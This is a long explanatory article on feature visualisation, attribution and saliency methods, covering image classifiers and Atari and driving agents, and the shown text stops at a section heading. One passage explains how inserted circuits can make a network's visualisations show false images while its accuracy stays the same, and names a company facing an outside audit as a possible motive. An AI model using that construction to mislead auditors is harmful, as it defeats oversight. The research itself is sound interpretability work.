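# Feature visualisation and attribution for reinforcement-learning agents, and where they fail

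## What feature visualisation and attribution do, and how well they work on image classifiers

Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of methods for working out how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Feature visualisation produces images that show what a chosen part of the network responds to. Attribution divides one particular output among the inputs, or the internal activations, that produced it. Researchers developed both on image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, and later tried them on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which play video games, cross mazes or choose chess moves. The methods have a patchy record on agents, and the evidence is mixed even on the classifiers they were designed for.

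### A trained agent as a network

At each time step an agent receives an observation, often a small colour image of the game screen. An image of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, for example, contains 12,288 numbers. The first layers of the network are usually convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over the image, and each filter produces a map of its responses, called a channel, with one number per position. A layer with 32 filters therefore outputs 32 channels. Later convolutional layers take these channels as their input, so a filter deep in the network can respond to a combination of edges and colours spread over a larger area. The convolutional layers are followed by dense layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the layer before. Between layers the network usually sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. The network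 has two outputs. The policy gives each available action a probability, and the value function estimates the total future reward as a single number.

Reward is the number that the environment returns after each action, for instance ten points for a coin. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is slightly below one. With γ = 0.999, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. Actor-critic training, a common method, makes the policy (the actor) more likely to choose actions that turned out better than the value function (the critic) predicted, and moves the value function's predictions towards the discounted rewards that followed.

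An image classifier has much the same front end. Its last layer outputs one score per category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled, whereas the images an agent trains on depend on its own actions. The standard dataset is ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Much of the classic work on visualisation concerns one network trained on ImageNet, GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1.

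### Making an image that activates a feature

A feature is a channel, or a direction in a layer's activations, that responds to some property of the input. Let a(x) stand for the activation of a chosen feature when the network receives the image x. Gradient-based feature visualisation (the other common name is activation maximisation) holds the weights of the network fixed and searches for the x that maximises

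a(x) − λR(x),

where R is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its strength. The search starts from random noise. At each step the program computes how the objective would change with every pixel and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)],

with η as the step size. The calculation is the same as in training, with the roles exchanged: training adjusts the weights for given images, and here the image changes for given weights. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the idea to work by Erhan and colleagues from 2009 and note that the problem is non-convex. The search therefore finds a local maximum, and another random start may end in another image.

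Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set the standard recipe in *Feature Visualization*. They list several targets to maximise: a single neuron at one position, a channel over all positions, a whole layer, or one of the classifier's categories. For a category, they preferred to maximise the logit rather than the probability, because the easiest way to raise a softmax probability is often to lower the other categories' scores, which leaves an image with little of the intended object in it. They also said that maximising the probability may give worse images simply because optimising through the softmax is harder.

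Without any penalty, the method fails because it produces an image full of fine-grained noise, to which the feature responds very strongly but in which a person recognises nothing. Olah and colleagues thought the noise came partly from strided convolutions and pooling, the operations by which a network skips positions or merges neighbouring ones. Both create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and repeated steps along the gradient add that pattern to the image. They also connected the noise with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

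The remedies differ in how much they assume about images. The simplest is the penalty R. Common choices are the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and the sum of the squared pixel values. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing vision networks, uses both. These penalties suppress noise, but they also suppress real edges because edges are just as abrupt as noise.

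Jitter also reduces this noise. Before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels, and often rotates and rescales it slightly. A noise pattern that activates the feature only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops doing so after a shift, so the steps that build it up tend to cancel. An eye or a patch of fur still activates its feature after a small shift, so it survives. *Feature Visualization* used a shift of up to 16 pixels, a change of scale of up to 5 per cent, a rotation of up to 5 degrees and a second shift of up to 8 pixels at each of 2,560 steps.

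The same paper also changes the coordinates of the search. It describes the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies (its Fourier transform), scaled so that each frequency carries equal energy, and removes the usual correlations between colours. This leaves the maxima where they were but changes the direction of steepest ascent, which no longer favours high frequencies so heavily. The paper does not establish for certain whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different maxima.

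The method at the far end of this range uses a learned prior. A second network, trained to generate realistic images, produces the candidates, and the search runs over that generator's inputs. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator.

### Dataset examples

An older, cruder alternative to optimisation is to pass a large set of real images through the network and keep the images, or patches of them, to which the feature responds most strongly. These dataset examples are always realistic, and one can also look at images that produce weak or middling responses. However, correlations in the data can make it hard to tell which part of an image the feature responds to. If every cow in the photographs stands on grass, the top images for a grass feature and a cow feature may look alike. Olah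 and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that an optimised image contains, at least in principle, only what raises the activation.

Optimised images and dataset examples were used together to interpret one GoogLeNet channel. A single optimised image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, suggesting that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. Several images were then optimised at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward-curving edges, which suggested that the channel detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this interpretation, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

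The selection and cropping of examples can affect what a feature appears to mean. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to only a few small patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image doesn't show what activated them. Cropping to the patch helps. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, a preprint by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), criticises the practice of accepting every image above an activation cutoff, because most of the images collected are barely above it, and a small change in the cutoff can replace many of the examples and seem to change the feature's meaning.

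### Attribution

Feature visualisation describes a feature in general, while attribution concerns one output for one input, such as the value function's estimate for a particular screen. Suppose an output is 3u − 2v, with activations u = 2 and v = 1. The output is 4, with an attribution of +6 to u and −2 to v. Contributions that raise the output are called positive attribution, and those that lower it are called negative attribution. For an agent's value function, one would hope to find positive attribution on a coin and negative attribution on an enemy.

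Real networks are not linear, so attribution needs a rule for dividing the output among the activations. A simple rule multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. This uses the gradient at a single point, but the gradient may be quite different at lower activations. Integrated gradients, which several of the agent studies use, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. An attribution drawn over the input image is called a saliency map. Many saliency maps show only the size of each contribution, not its sign.

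A channel can activate strongly without receiving large attribution. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects an ear. In the layers before it, some channels respond strongly to the ear and others to the background, but only the response to the ear contributes to the neuron. Attribution to a hidden layer is therefore a useful complement to feature visualisation. Attribution identifies the channel and position that mattered, and the visualisation suggests what the channel responds to. Attribution has had problems of its own, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports that many saliency methods failed simple sanity checks before researchers began to design more careful ones.

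### Probes, interventions and ways to regroup channels

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some quantity from a layer's activations. To test whether an agent's network represents the position of a key, one records the activations and the key's position on many screens, then fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the position. High accuracy on new screens shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that later layers use it. The probe's weights also define a direction in activation space, which can be visualised in the same way as a channel. *Probing the Probes* (2025) does this for concepts such as boat, car and horse, and reports that without the random transformations of the 2017 recipe, the images again tend to fill with high-frequency artefacts.

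An intervention tests whether a supposed cause changes the agent's behaviour. Researchers remove an object from the screen, set a channel to zero or another value, or edit the weights, and then record what the agent does. Interventions give more direct evidence about causes than the other methods do, but a drastic one can push the network into a state that never arises in normal play, in which case the result is little guide to how the agent normally behaves.

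Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) condenses many channels into a few combinations of channels. The activations form a table with one row for every position in every image and one column for every channel. NMF approximates this table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One contains the channel combinations, and the other gives the amount of each combination at each position. Because the combinations can only add together and never cancel, each one tends to be easier to name.

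A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list. It has one hidden layer, wider than the layer under study, and is trained to reproduce the original activations while keeping nearly all of its hidden units at zero on any given input. Researchers use it because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, one GoogLeNet channel in *Feature Visualization* responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. If a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has neurons, a longer and sparser list may separate them. The new features have no labels, so finding out what each one responds to still requires dataset examples or optimised images.

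### The method at its best

GoogLeNet is the main example of feature visualisation working well. Olah and colleagues published images for every channel of the network. Early layers respond to edges and then textures, middle layers to patterns and parts of objects, and later layers to whole objects or scenes. Training did not explicitly require channels that people can name, which makes this order a significant finding. When the search for images rewards variety, one channel in a late layer yields several types of ball. Olah and colleagues also visualised random directions in activation space, which combine many channels, and found that the images often looked meaningful, but less often than those for single channels.

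Zhu and Cangelosi repeated the exercise on newer networks: three convolutional ones (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2) and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The images from all four networks showed red and black spots for the ladybird category and orange and black wings for the monarch butterfly. In MobileNet, channels progressed from oriented edges through honeycombs and grids to fur, eyes and flower-like shapes. The transformer's images were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi interpreted the images themselves, already knowing the name of each category.

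Feature visualisation does worse on measurements that leave less room for generous interpretation. Görgün and colleagues made images for ImageNet categories by several methods, then classified them with both ResNet50, the network used to generate them, and CLIP, an independent network trained to match pictures with text.

| How the images came about | ResNet50 picks the intended category | CLIP picks the intended category |
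|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation in Fourier coordinates (the 2017 approach) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO, a 2023 refinement that fixes the strength of each frequency | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which also matches stored training statistics | 100% | 29.9% |
| Matching the activations of real images (their own method) | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs that ResNet50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

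In the first row, the search had raised one category's logit as far as it could, yet in nearly four out of five cases ResNet50 gave some other category a higher logit. An image that strongly activates a feature can evidently also contain much else, some of which strongly affects the output.

Experiments with people suggest the same conclusion. Geirhos and colleagues discuss two 2021 studies, by Borowski and colleagues and by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants had to tell which natural images would strongly activate a given unit. In the Borowski study, optimised images let people answer above chance, though the task was lenient because one of the two photographs activated the unit extremely strongly and the other hardly at all. Strongly activating photographs helped people more than optimised images did.

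### Whether the images describe the network

*Don't trust your eyes* (ICML 2024) is the most thorough test of feature visualisation so far. Its first question is whether an adversary who controls a network could make its visualisations show anything at all while the network kept working as before.

They could. The trick uses a small circuit. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and train a separate detector E that puts out 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from the optimisation process. The detector's task is easy, since such images start as noise and never come to look like photographs; it was right 99.49 per cent of the time. Then, with k a large constant, add three more units:

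B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B falls to zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C falls to zero and A equals D. A therefore responds to feathers in every real picture, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to all the output units of Inception-V1 and shuffled the units' visualisations. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a slightly different circuit, they made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

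Another construction works without a detector, because optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. It adds units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive over the whole range of natural activations and respond only above it. With these units added, the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change. Both constructions require someone who wants to deceive, such as a company facing an outside audit, and nobody inserts such circuits into a game-playing agent by accident. More generally, they show that a unit's behaviour on optimised images can be unrelated to its behaviour on real ones.

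The paper therefore looked for a similar separation in an unmodified Inception-V1. It used units in the last layer, where the category each unit should detect is known. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the similarity of two images was measured by the rank correlation between the activations they cause, scaled so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs from the same category and 0 that of two photographs from different categories. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane is. The similarity rose only in the last third.

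In two other sets of photographs, one consisting entirely of objects from outside ImageNet's categories, two photographs of the same kind of object still had far more similar activations than a photograph and a visualisation, except in the last few layers. This gap is therefore not explained by optimised images being unusual in the way these photographs are.

The evidence is narrower than the paper's summary, which says that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. It comes from ten randomly chosen categories with ten visualisations each, and covers one network, one visualisation method and only output units. Low scores in the earliest layers matter little, as the authors acknowledge, because a picture may have the wrong colours and fine texture and still show the right object. The correlation is also computed over all the activations in a layer, so it would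 be low even if the few units with most influence on "cat" agreed well and the thousands of others did not. The low score in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because *Feature Visualization* had described their channels as responding to parts of objects, and a visualisation of "cat" should share those parts with a natural image of a cat.

The last part of the paper proves a limit on what anyone could learn from a perfect visualisation. Suppose a unit computes a function f with values between 0 and 1, and you know the images at which f is largest and smallest, and its values there. If you predict f on any other image by guessing the midpoint of those two values, your error is at most half the range between them. The theorem shows that, in general, no other way of using the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. A one-dimensional example shows why. One function stays at 0 until the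 halfway point and then climbs to 1, while another climbs from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Both have a minimum at the left end and a maximum at the right end, so the same visualisation fits both. At the halfway point one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least a half for one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues prove this for neural networks, including those that fit their training data as well as possible, and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the guaranteed error shrinks to a quarter of the range. In these cases, there is no guaranteed way to tell even whether f(x) is nearer its maximum or its minimum. Reliable prediction is possible for constant functions and for straight lines in one dimension, but these are too simple to need visualising.

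This is a worst-case result, as the paper says, and it does not contradict the participants who did better than chance. A particular observer may happen to predict a particular unit well, but there is no known way to tell in advance when this will happen. The result also concerns good predictions for every possible image, whereas researchers usually care about the images the network actually receives. The same argument applies to dataset examples. The top ten photographs for a unit pass the test of similar activations almost by definition, yet two functions can share their ten highest points and differ widely elsewhere. The paper's practical advice to use feature visualisation to form hypotheses, and something else to confirm them, seems right and modest.

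### Newer objectives

Since then, most work has tried to repair the method by no longer maximising activation alone. Görgün and colleagues, whose images did so well in the table, use a different objective. Their program records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to a set of real reference images, then adjusts the new image until its activations have the same distribution in each channel. This removes repeated motifs, which are rare in real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people rated these images as clearer than those of the rival methods, and their free descriptions came closer to the true category. The method also partly answers the criticism from Geirhos and colleagues, because it optimises for something close to what their test measures, similar activations in the intermediate layers. But the references are photographs of the category, or patches that already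 activate the neuron, so some of the clarity must come from them, and they can reintroduce correlations such as the cow on its grass. Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its attribution to the target neuron to keep such background out.

Zhou and colleagues formalise the trade-off between activating a feature strongly and staying close to natural images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the feature's activation. The distribution closest to p with a chosen average activation is proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)). At β = 0 this is p itself, and as β grows, images with high activation gain weight smoothly, with no cutoff. In a two-dimensional toy model, this distribution stayed closer to the original than a cutoff with the same average activation did (a distance of 0.51 against 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, at the highest level they tried). For DINOv3, a real vision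 network, they draw samples with a diffusion model, a generator trained on images. This brings back the old problem of the learned prior, and using the method on any other kind of input would first require a good generator of that input.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studied a network that predicts the responses of regions of the human brain. It optimised images for a region that responds to faces, from several starting points. The image with the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response, and the paper recommends choosing among the runs by eye. That is sensible here because decades of neuroscience have established that the region responds to faces, but choosing the most recognisable image can easily mislead researchers when nobody yet understands the feature.

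### Pixels as input, and vision-like networks

The networks discussed so far all have to distinguish many visual patterns. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog in varied poses, lighting and settings, and a classifier that couldn't tell fur from grass, or one kind of ear from another, would fail at its task. A network is vision-like if its task requires it to distinguish many visual patterns in this way, whatever the format of its input.

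An agent can take pixels as input without learning the kind of visual features that image classifiers learn. In a game where the coin is always the same yellow disc, drawn from the same dozen pixels, and nothing else is yellow, a filter that responds to one yellow pixel beside a black one finds every coin. The agent may play perfectly, and a probe may read the coin's position from its activations without error, though no layer contains anything comparable to GoogLeNet's detectors for fur or balls. A search over all possible images can find countless ways to activate the filter, few of which look like a coin. Gradient-based visualisation largely failed on Atari and CoinRun agents.

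Some of the standard remedies also rely on assumptions that hold for photographs. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a shift of 16 pixels or a rotation of 5 degrees, so it is reasonable to require that a visualisation withstand both. On a game screen with a speed gauge in one corner, position matters, and nothing in the game appears tilted. Dataset examples do not depend on these assumptions and require only recorded play. Attribution, probes and interventions do not depend on them either, and they apply just as well to a chess network whose input is a table of piece positions.

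## Atari agents, where optimised images fail and a learned generator helps

Since 2013, Atari 2600 games have been a standard benchmark for agents that learn from pixels. The usual input is a stack of the four latest frames, in greyscale and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. A network without memory needs several frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. An optimised input for such an agent is also a stack of four frames, 28,224 numbers in all, and can contain movement and blinking as well as shapes.

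Many Atari agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN gives each action a Q-value, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, rather than using a separate policy output.

### The Atari Zoo

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) provides agents trained by seven algorithms across 55 games, with software for inspecting them. The software connects the agents to Lucid, a package for gradient-based feature visualisation. Such and colleagues tried it on DQN and on Rainbow, a refined DQN that predicts a probability for each of many possible reward totals instead of only their average. They used jitter alone for most images, but for some they added a total variation penalty and a penalty that pushes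 unneeded pixels towards zero.

The results were mixed. First-layer images looked like edge detectors, but the filters themselves were less crisp than those of image classifiers, perhaps because the games are visually simpler than photographs. Images from the third convolutional layer, the last one, were more suggestive. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots at enemies and must surface for oxygen, they seemed to show particular kinds of object, some of which blinked from frame to frame. In Pong they contained vertical lines and small ball-like shapes.

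An image optimised for one of Rainbow's Seaquest outputs, which represents a low total reward, appeared to show the submarine and the seabed. Such and colleagues found nothing comparable when they maximised or minimised DQN's Q-values. Both networks have the same three convolutional layers and play the same game, so Seaquest's simple graphics can't fully explain DQN's poor images. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from a few images from one representative run of each algorithm.

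The Zoo's software also finds dataset examples in recorded play, and these often showed what a neuron responded to when its optimised image was unclear. One Rainbow neuron had an optimised image full of blinking objects, and the patches that activated it most showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of oxygen and exploded. Another neuron's optimised image was obscure, but its patches showed the submarine close to the surface. Such and colleagues also watched a film of the activations in an agent trained by a third algorithm, Ape-X, and noticed a neuron that tracked the submarine. They confirmed this with the neuron's patches. They suggested constraining the search for optimised images with a generative model of Atari frames.

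### Direct optimisation on a deep Q-network

A few months later, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) built a generator of this kind in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They wrote that they knew of no earlier activation maximisation on agents, so they seem to have arrived at the idea independently. They first tried to optimise images for a DQN without a generator, using a regularisation method designed for image classifiers, then total variation, Gaussian blurring, and random jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping. Each time, the result was what they call a fooling example, an input that activates the network strongly but looks nothing like a state of the game.

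Their explanation is that the agent's features are "not complex enough" to reconstruct a meaningful picture. The search then has nothing to guide it towards a real frame, as with the coin that can be identified from two pixels. *Understanding RL Vision*, an article about an agent for the platform game CoinRun, gives a similar explanation, based on simple visual shortcuts.

This is plausible, but Rupprecht and colleagues inferred the complexity of the features from the bad images and did not measure it. Fooling examples alone cannot establish it, because classifiers have them too. Optimisation without a regulariser fills a classifier's images with noise, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) notes that game-playing policies, like classifiers, are sensitive to imperceptible changes in the input. The explanation has to account for why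 jitter and blurring make the classifier's images interpretable but not the agent's. The standard of success was also demanding. A Q-value need not depend on the score display or the colour of the water, so an image containing only what raises the Q-value would look unlike a game frame even if the method had worked perfectly.

In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to control simulated robot arms and reach for a red ball using camera images. For some agents the scene always looked the same, while for others the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every time step. If poor features cause the bad images, the more varied training should produce better ones.

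Varied training produced more structured images only for hidden layers. The agents with varied training had more edge-like, higher-contrast images in the first convolutional layer, and second-layer images that resembled the red ball surrounded by blue-green. Images for the value function and the policy remained largely uninterpretable with either kind of training. These outputs depend on how the arm and the ball are arranged, and many arrangements can give the same value, so perhaps no single image could represent them all. But Dai and colleagues ran the search for only 20 steps, compared with 2,560 in the standard recipe for classifiers, and reaching for a red ball takes little visual skill even in a varied scene. A stronger search or a harder task might have produced better output images.

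Dai and colleagues' experiment also shows that an optimised image can be a poor guide to a filter's importance. The image for one first-layer filter was almost black, yet setting that filter to zero reduced the agent's success rate from 81 to 72 per cent.

### A generator trained on the agent's own frames

Rupprecht and colleagues fix this by searching only among images that a generator can produce. They recorded 10,000 frames while the trained agent played, taking a random action one time in ten, and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder network compresses a frame into a code of 100 numbers, each with a mean and a spread. Its decoder network samples a value for each number using that mean and spread, then turns the values back into a frame. After training, the decoder alone can produce new frames from random codes.

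A standard autoencoder minimises the average error over all pixels. This works badly for Pong, where the ball is tiny. The autoencoder can leave the ball out at almost no cost, and the agent then has nothing to hit. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained theirs on a sum of three losses,

L = L_p + ηL_a + λL_KL, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.0001.

L_p is the squared error between the original frame and its reconstruction, with each pixel weighted by its saliency. A pixel's saliency is how strongly the agent's output responds to a small change in that pixel. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the submarine and nearby enemies. Saliency maps of Atari agents can be misleading, but here the map only determines which details the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct most accurately.

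L_a is ‖A(s) − A(ŝ)‖², where A(s) and A(ŝ) are the agent's lists of Q-values for the original frame s and its reconstruction ŝ. It penalises a reconstruction that changes the Q-values, even if the reconstruction looks right.

L_KL keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Without it, the codes of real frames might occupy a few scattered regions, and a random code would probably decode into nonsense.

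The search then starts from a random code and changes the code instead of the pixels. At each step, the decoder draws a frame, the agent computes its Q-values, and gradient descent adjusts the code to lower

E = T(Q-values) + αR,

where R again penalises codes far from the normal distribution and T specifies the kind of state wanted.

To find a state that favours one action, T is simply minus that action's Q-value. The other targets use a soft maximum of the Q-values q₁, …, q_m,

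softmax-value(q) = Σ qᵢe^(βqᵢ) / Σ e^(βqᵢ),

and the matching soft minimum. A larger β brings them closer to the true maximum and minimum. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 5, 4 and 1. With β = 3, the soft maximum is 4.95 and the soft minimum is 1.00. Lowering the soft maximum leads to states in which even the best action is poor. Raising the soft minimum leads to states in which every action is good. Widening the gap between them, here 3.95, leads to sharply divided states, where one action is much better than another. (Rupprecht and colleagues print the last two targets with a sign that, in a search that minimises E, would produce the opposite of what they describe.)

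The learned-generator method produced images for about 50 games. In the underwater game Name This Game, a sharply divided state showed the diver close to the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, another showed enemies approaching from both sides while the player's health was low. A person can recognise these as critical moments, whereas the directly optimised images showed nothing recognisable.

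### Playing from reconstructed frames

If the autoencoder preserves everything the agent uses, the agent should play as well on reconstructed frames as on real ones. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this on three games, averaging the scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent receives | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Reconstructions from a plain autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
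| Reconstructions with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Reconstructions from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the saliency weighting recovered 12 of the 22 lost points, and the loss on the agent's outputs recovered the other 10. Atlantis is less informative because even the plain autoencoder lost few points. In Q*bert, the method largely failed, and the agent scored less than half as much as it did with real frames. The reconstructions must leave out or distort something that the Q*bert agent relies on, so a search with that generator could miss states that matter to the agent.

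The test is good because it measures lost information by its effect on play, but it covers only reconstructions of frames from actual play. The search can move to codes that no recorded frame produced, and the autoencoder's training included no check that the agent responds to images decoded from those codes as it would to the real situation.

### Flaws in Seaquest and in a driving simulator

The most persuasive results are the faults that Rupprecht and colleagues predicted from the images and then confirmed by running the agent. For each action in Seaquest, they searched for states that gave it a high Q-value. Many of the images showed an oxygen meter that was low or very low. The only sensible action then is to go up, but such images appeared for all the other actions too, so the researchers concluded that the agent had not learned to surface in time. When they let it play several games,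 it died mostly from suffocation and seldom from collisions.

The test confirms the fault but does not fully support the reasoning that led to it. An agent that often suffocates spends much of its time short of oxygen, so low oxygen meters were probably common among the 10,000 frames. The generator would then produce them often whatever the target. Counting low meters in images made from random codes, with no target, would show how much the search contributed to their frequency.

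One can also find this fault without a generator. Such and colleagues had already seen it in videos of Seaquest agents trained by three other algorithms. Those agents dived to the bottom and shot until the oxygen ran out, while agents trained with Q-values did surface. Rupprecht and colleagues had trained their DQN for only two million steps, and longer training might have fixed the fault. They acknowledge that one could find it in the recorded frames, but argue that looking through a handful of generated images is much easier.

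Rupprecht and colleagues also built a driving simulator. The agent received four frames in which colours marked the type of each object, such as car, pedestrian or traffic light. It trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The researchers then generated 16 states with low expected reward. These contained other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent ignored pedestrians, and when they moved it to a version of the simulator in which people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran pedestrians over.

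Here too, the generator is another possible explanation for what the images lacked, because it learned from the agent's own driving. If the pedestrians were careful during that driving, the recorded frames contained few or no imminent collisions, and the search could hardly have produced one even for an agent that expected very low reward after a collision. The saliency weighting adds to the problem because it gives little weight to objects the agent ignores, so the generator may draw them badly. The images were good evidence of a gap in the training data, which is also how Rupprecht and colleagues describe the result, but only the test drive showed that the gap affected the agent's behaviour.

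They noticed another possible fault in a driving agent whose richer input included depth. Most of the states that favoured braking contained cars or people, but one showed an empty road. Needless braking is a familiar problem in automated driving. They described no test drive, so it remains a hypothesis that this agent brakes needlessly.

### What the generator contributes to the picture

A learned generator makes it hard to tell which parts of an image come from the network under study, as *Feature Visualization* had warned for classifiers. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the DQN never learned a meaningful policy, yet the method still produced reasonable images. Their realism came from the recorded frames, so it isn't evidence of what the agent had learned. Rupprecht and colleagues also report that images for a Seaquest agent trained with another algorithm, ACKTR, were almost identical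 in quality to those for the DQN. They take this as a sign that the method works for many kinds of agent, but we would also expect similar quality if it came from the generator.

To test whether the generator merely replays its training data, Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated state with its nearest training frame. They counted a pixel as different if a colour channel differed by more than 25 per cent. Of the generated states, 99 per cent differed in more than a tenth of their pixels, 73 per cent in more than a fifth, and 16 per cent in more than three tenths. The researchers describe the shared background as road, buildings and sky, so the figures seem to come from the driving simulator rather than Atari.

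The figures rule out simple copying, but they are weaker evidence that the new states are useful, or even possible. Shifting a building slightly changes many pixels and may not affect the agent's choice, while moving the ball in Pong changes only a few pixels and can reverse it. Blur also counts as novelty on this measure. A natural baseline would be the distance from fresh real frames to the nearest training frame. If 73 per cent of those fresh frames also differed in a fifth of their pixels, the generated states would be no more novel than ordinary new frames. The further a generated state lies from the recorded frames, the less reason there is to trust the image or the agent's response to it.

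In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues compared one generated frame with the training frame that had the closest value of the target function. The enemies were in different places, so the generator had rearranged familiar parts into a new state, as one would want. But the real frame showed the submarine in much the same situation. Ranking the 10,000 recorded frames by the target function would take less computation, avoid drawing errors, and miss only situations absent from those frames. The generator is therefore most useful for rare states, where it is also least reliable.

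Later work stays closer to real frames. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a generator that starts from a real Atari frame and looks for the smallest change that makes the agent choose another action. The paper also tests whether people without training in machine learning can use the results to spot a flawed agent, with the nearest real frames as the baseline. The same baseline would have suited the Seaquest images. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers a later method, GANterfactual-RL, which also generates altered frames but does not depend on a particular kind of agent.

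A generated frame can contain errors even when the method starts from a real one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a Ms. Pac-Man example in which the agent moves right and the 2021 method generates a frame in which it would move left. Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the generated frame, so the frame does not usefully explain why the agent would turn left.

Generators have improved since, and some now produce whole sequences of frames. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) describes a diffusion model of Atari frames in which agents can do all their training, with the real game used only to collect more data. A model like this should leave out fewer balls and characters. It would also draw convincing details that the agent ignores, and the only way to identify those is to change them one at a time and see whether the agent's outputs change.

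## Saliency maps of Atari agents, tested by changing the game

The best-known saliency maps of Atari agents also come from changing one detail of the screen at a time. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the screen, measured how much the output of the policy or the value function changed, and repeated this across the whole image. The map highlights the patches with the largest effect. Researchers soon began to use such maps to explain what agents were doing, and most of the later dispute is about whether that is justified.

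### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus and colleagues trained their agents with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. Each agent received one greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels per time step and carried information from earlier frames in a memory vector. To score the patch around pixel (i, j), take the current frame I, a blurred copy A of the whole frame, and a mask M that is largest at (i, j) and fades out over the surrounding pixels. The perturbed frame is

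I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. I′ is blurry near (i, j) and sharp everywhere else. The saliency of the patch for the policy is

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²,

where u is the list of the policy's logits. For the value function V it is

S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))².

They scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 perturbed frames per map, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen.

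Computing the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel takes much less computation, and earlier work on agents had used it. Greydanus and colleagues found gradient maps hard to read, which they explained by saying that following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic frames, towards changes with no physical meaning. Covering a patch with a grey square, another common choice, adds new edges to the frame. Blurring a patch adds little and mainly removes information about exact position. A blurred Pong ball, for example, is still in the frame, but the agent is less certain where it is.

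The formula has two drawbacks. Squaring discards the sign, so the map doesn't show whether an object made the chosen action more or less likely. Blurring a patch of uniform colour doesn't change it, so empty space scores zero even if the agent depends on its being empty.

A high score establishes only that blurring the patch changes the network's output. The claim that the agent is aiming at the patch, tracking it or avoiding it is a hypothesis, and confirming it requires evidence beyond the map that suggested it.

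### Six games and some planted hints
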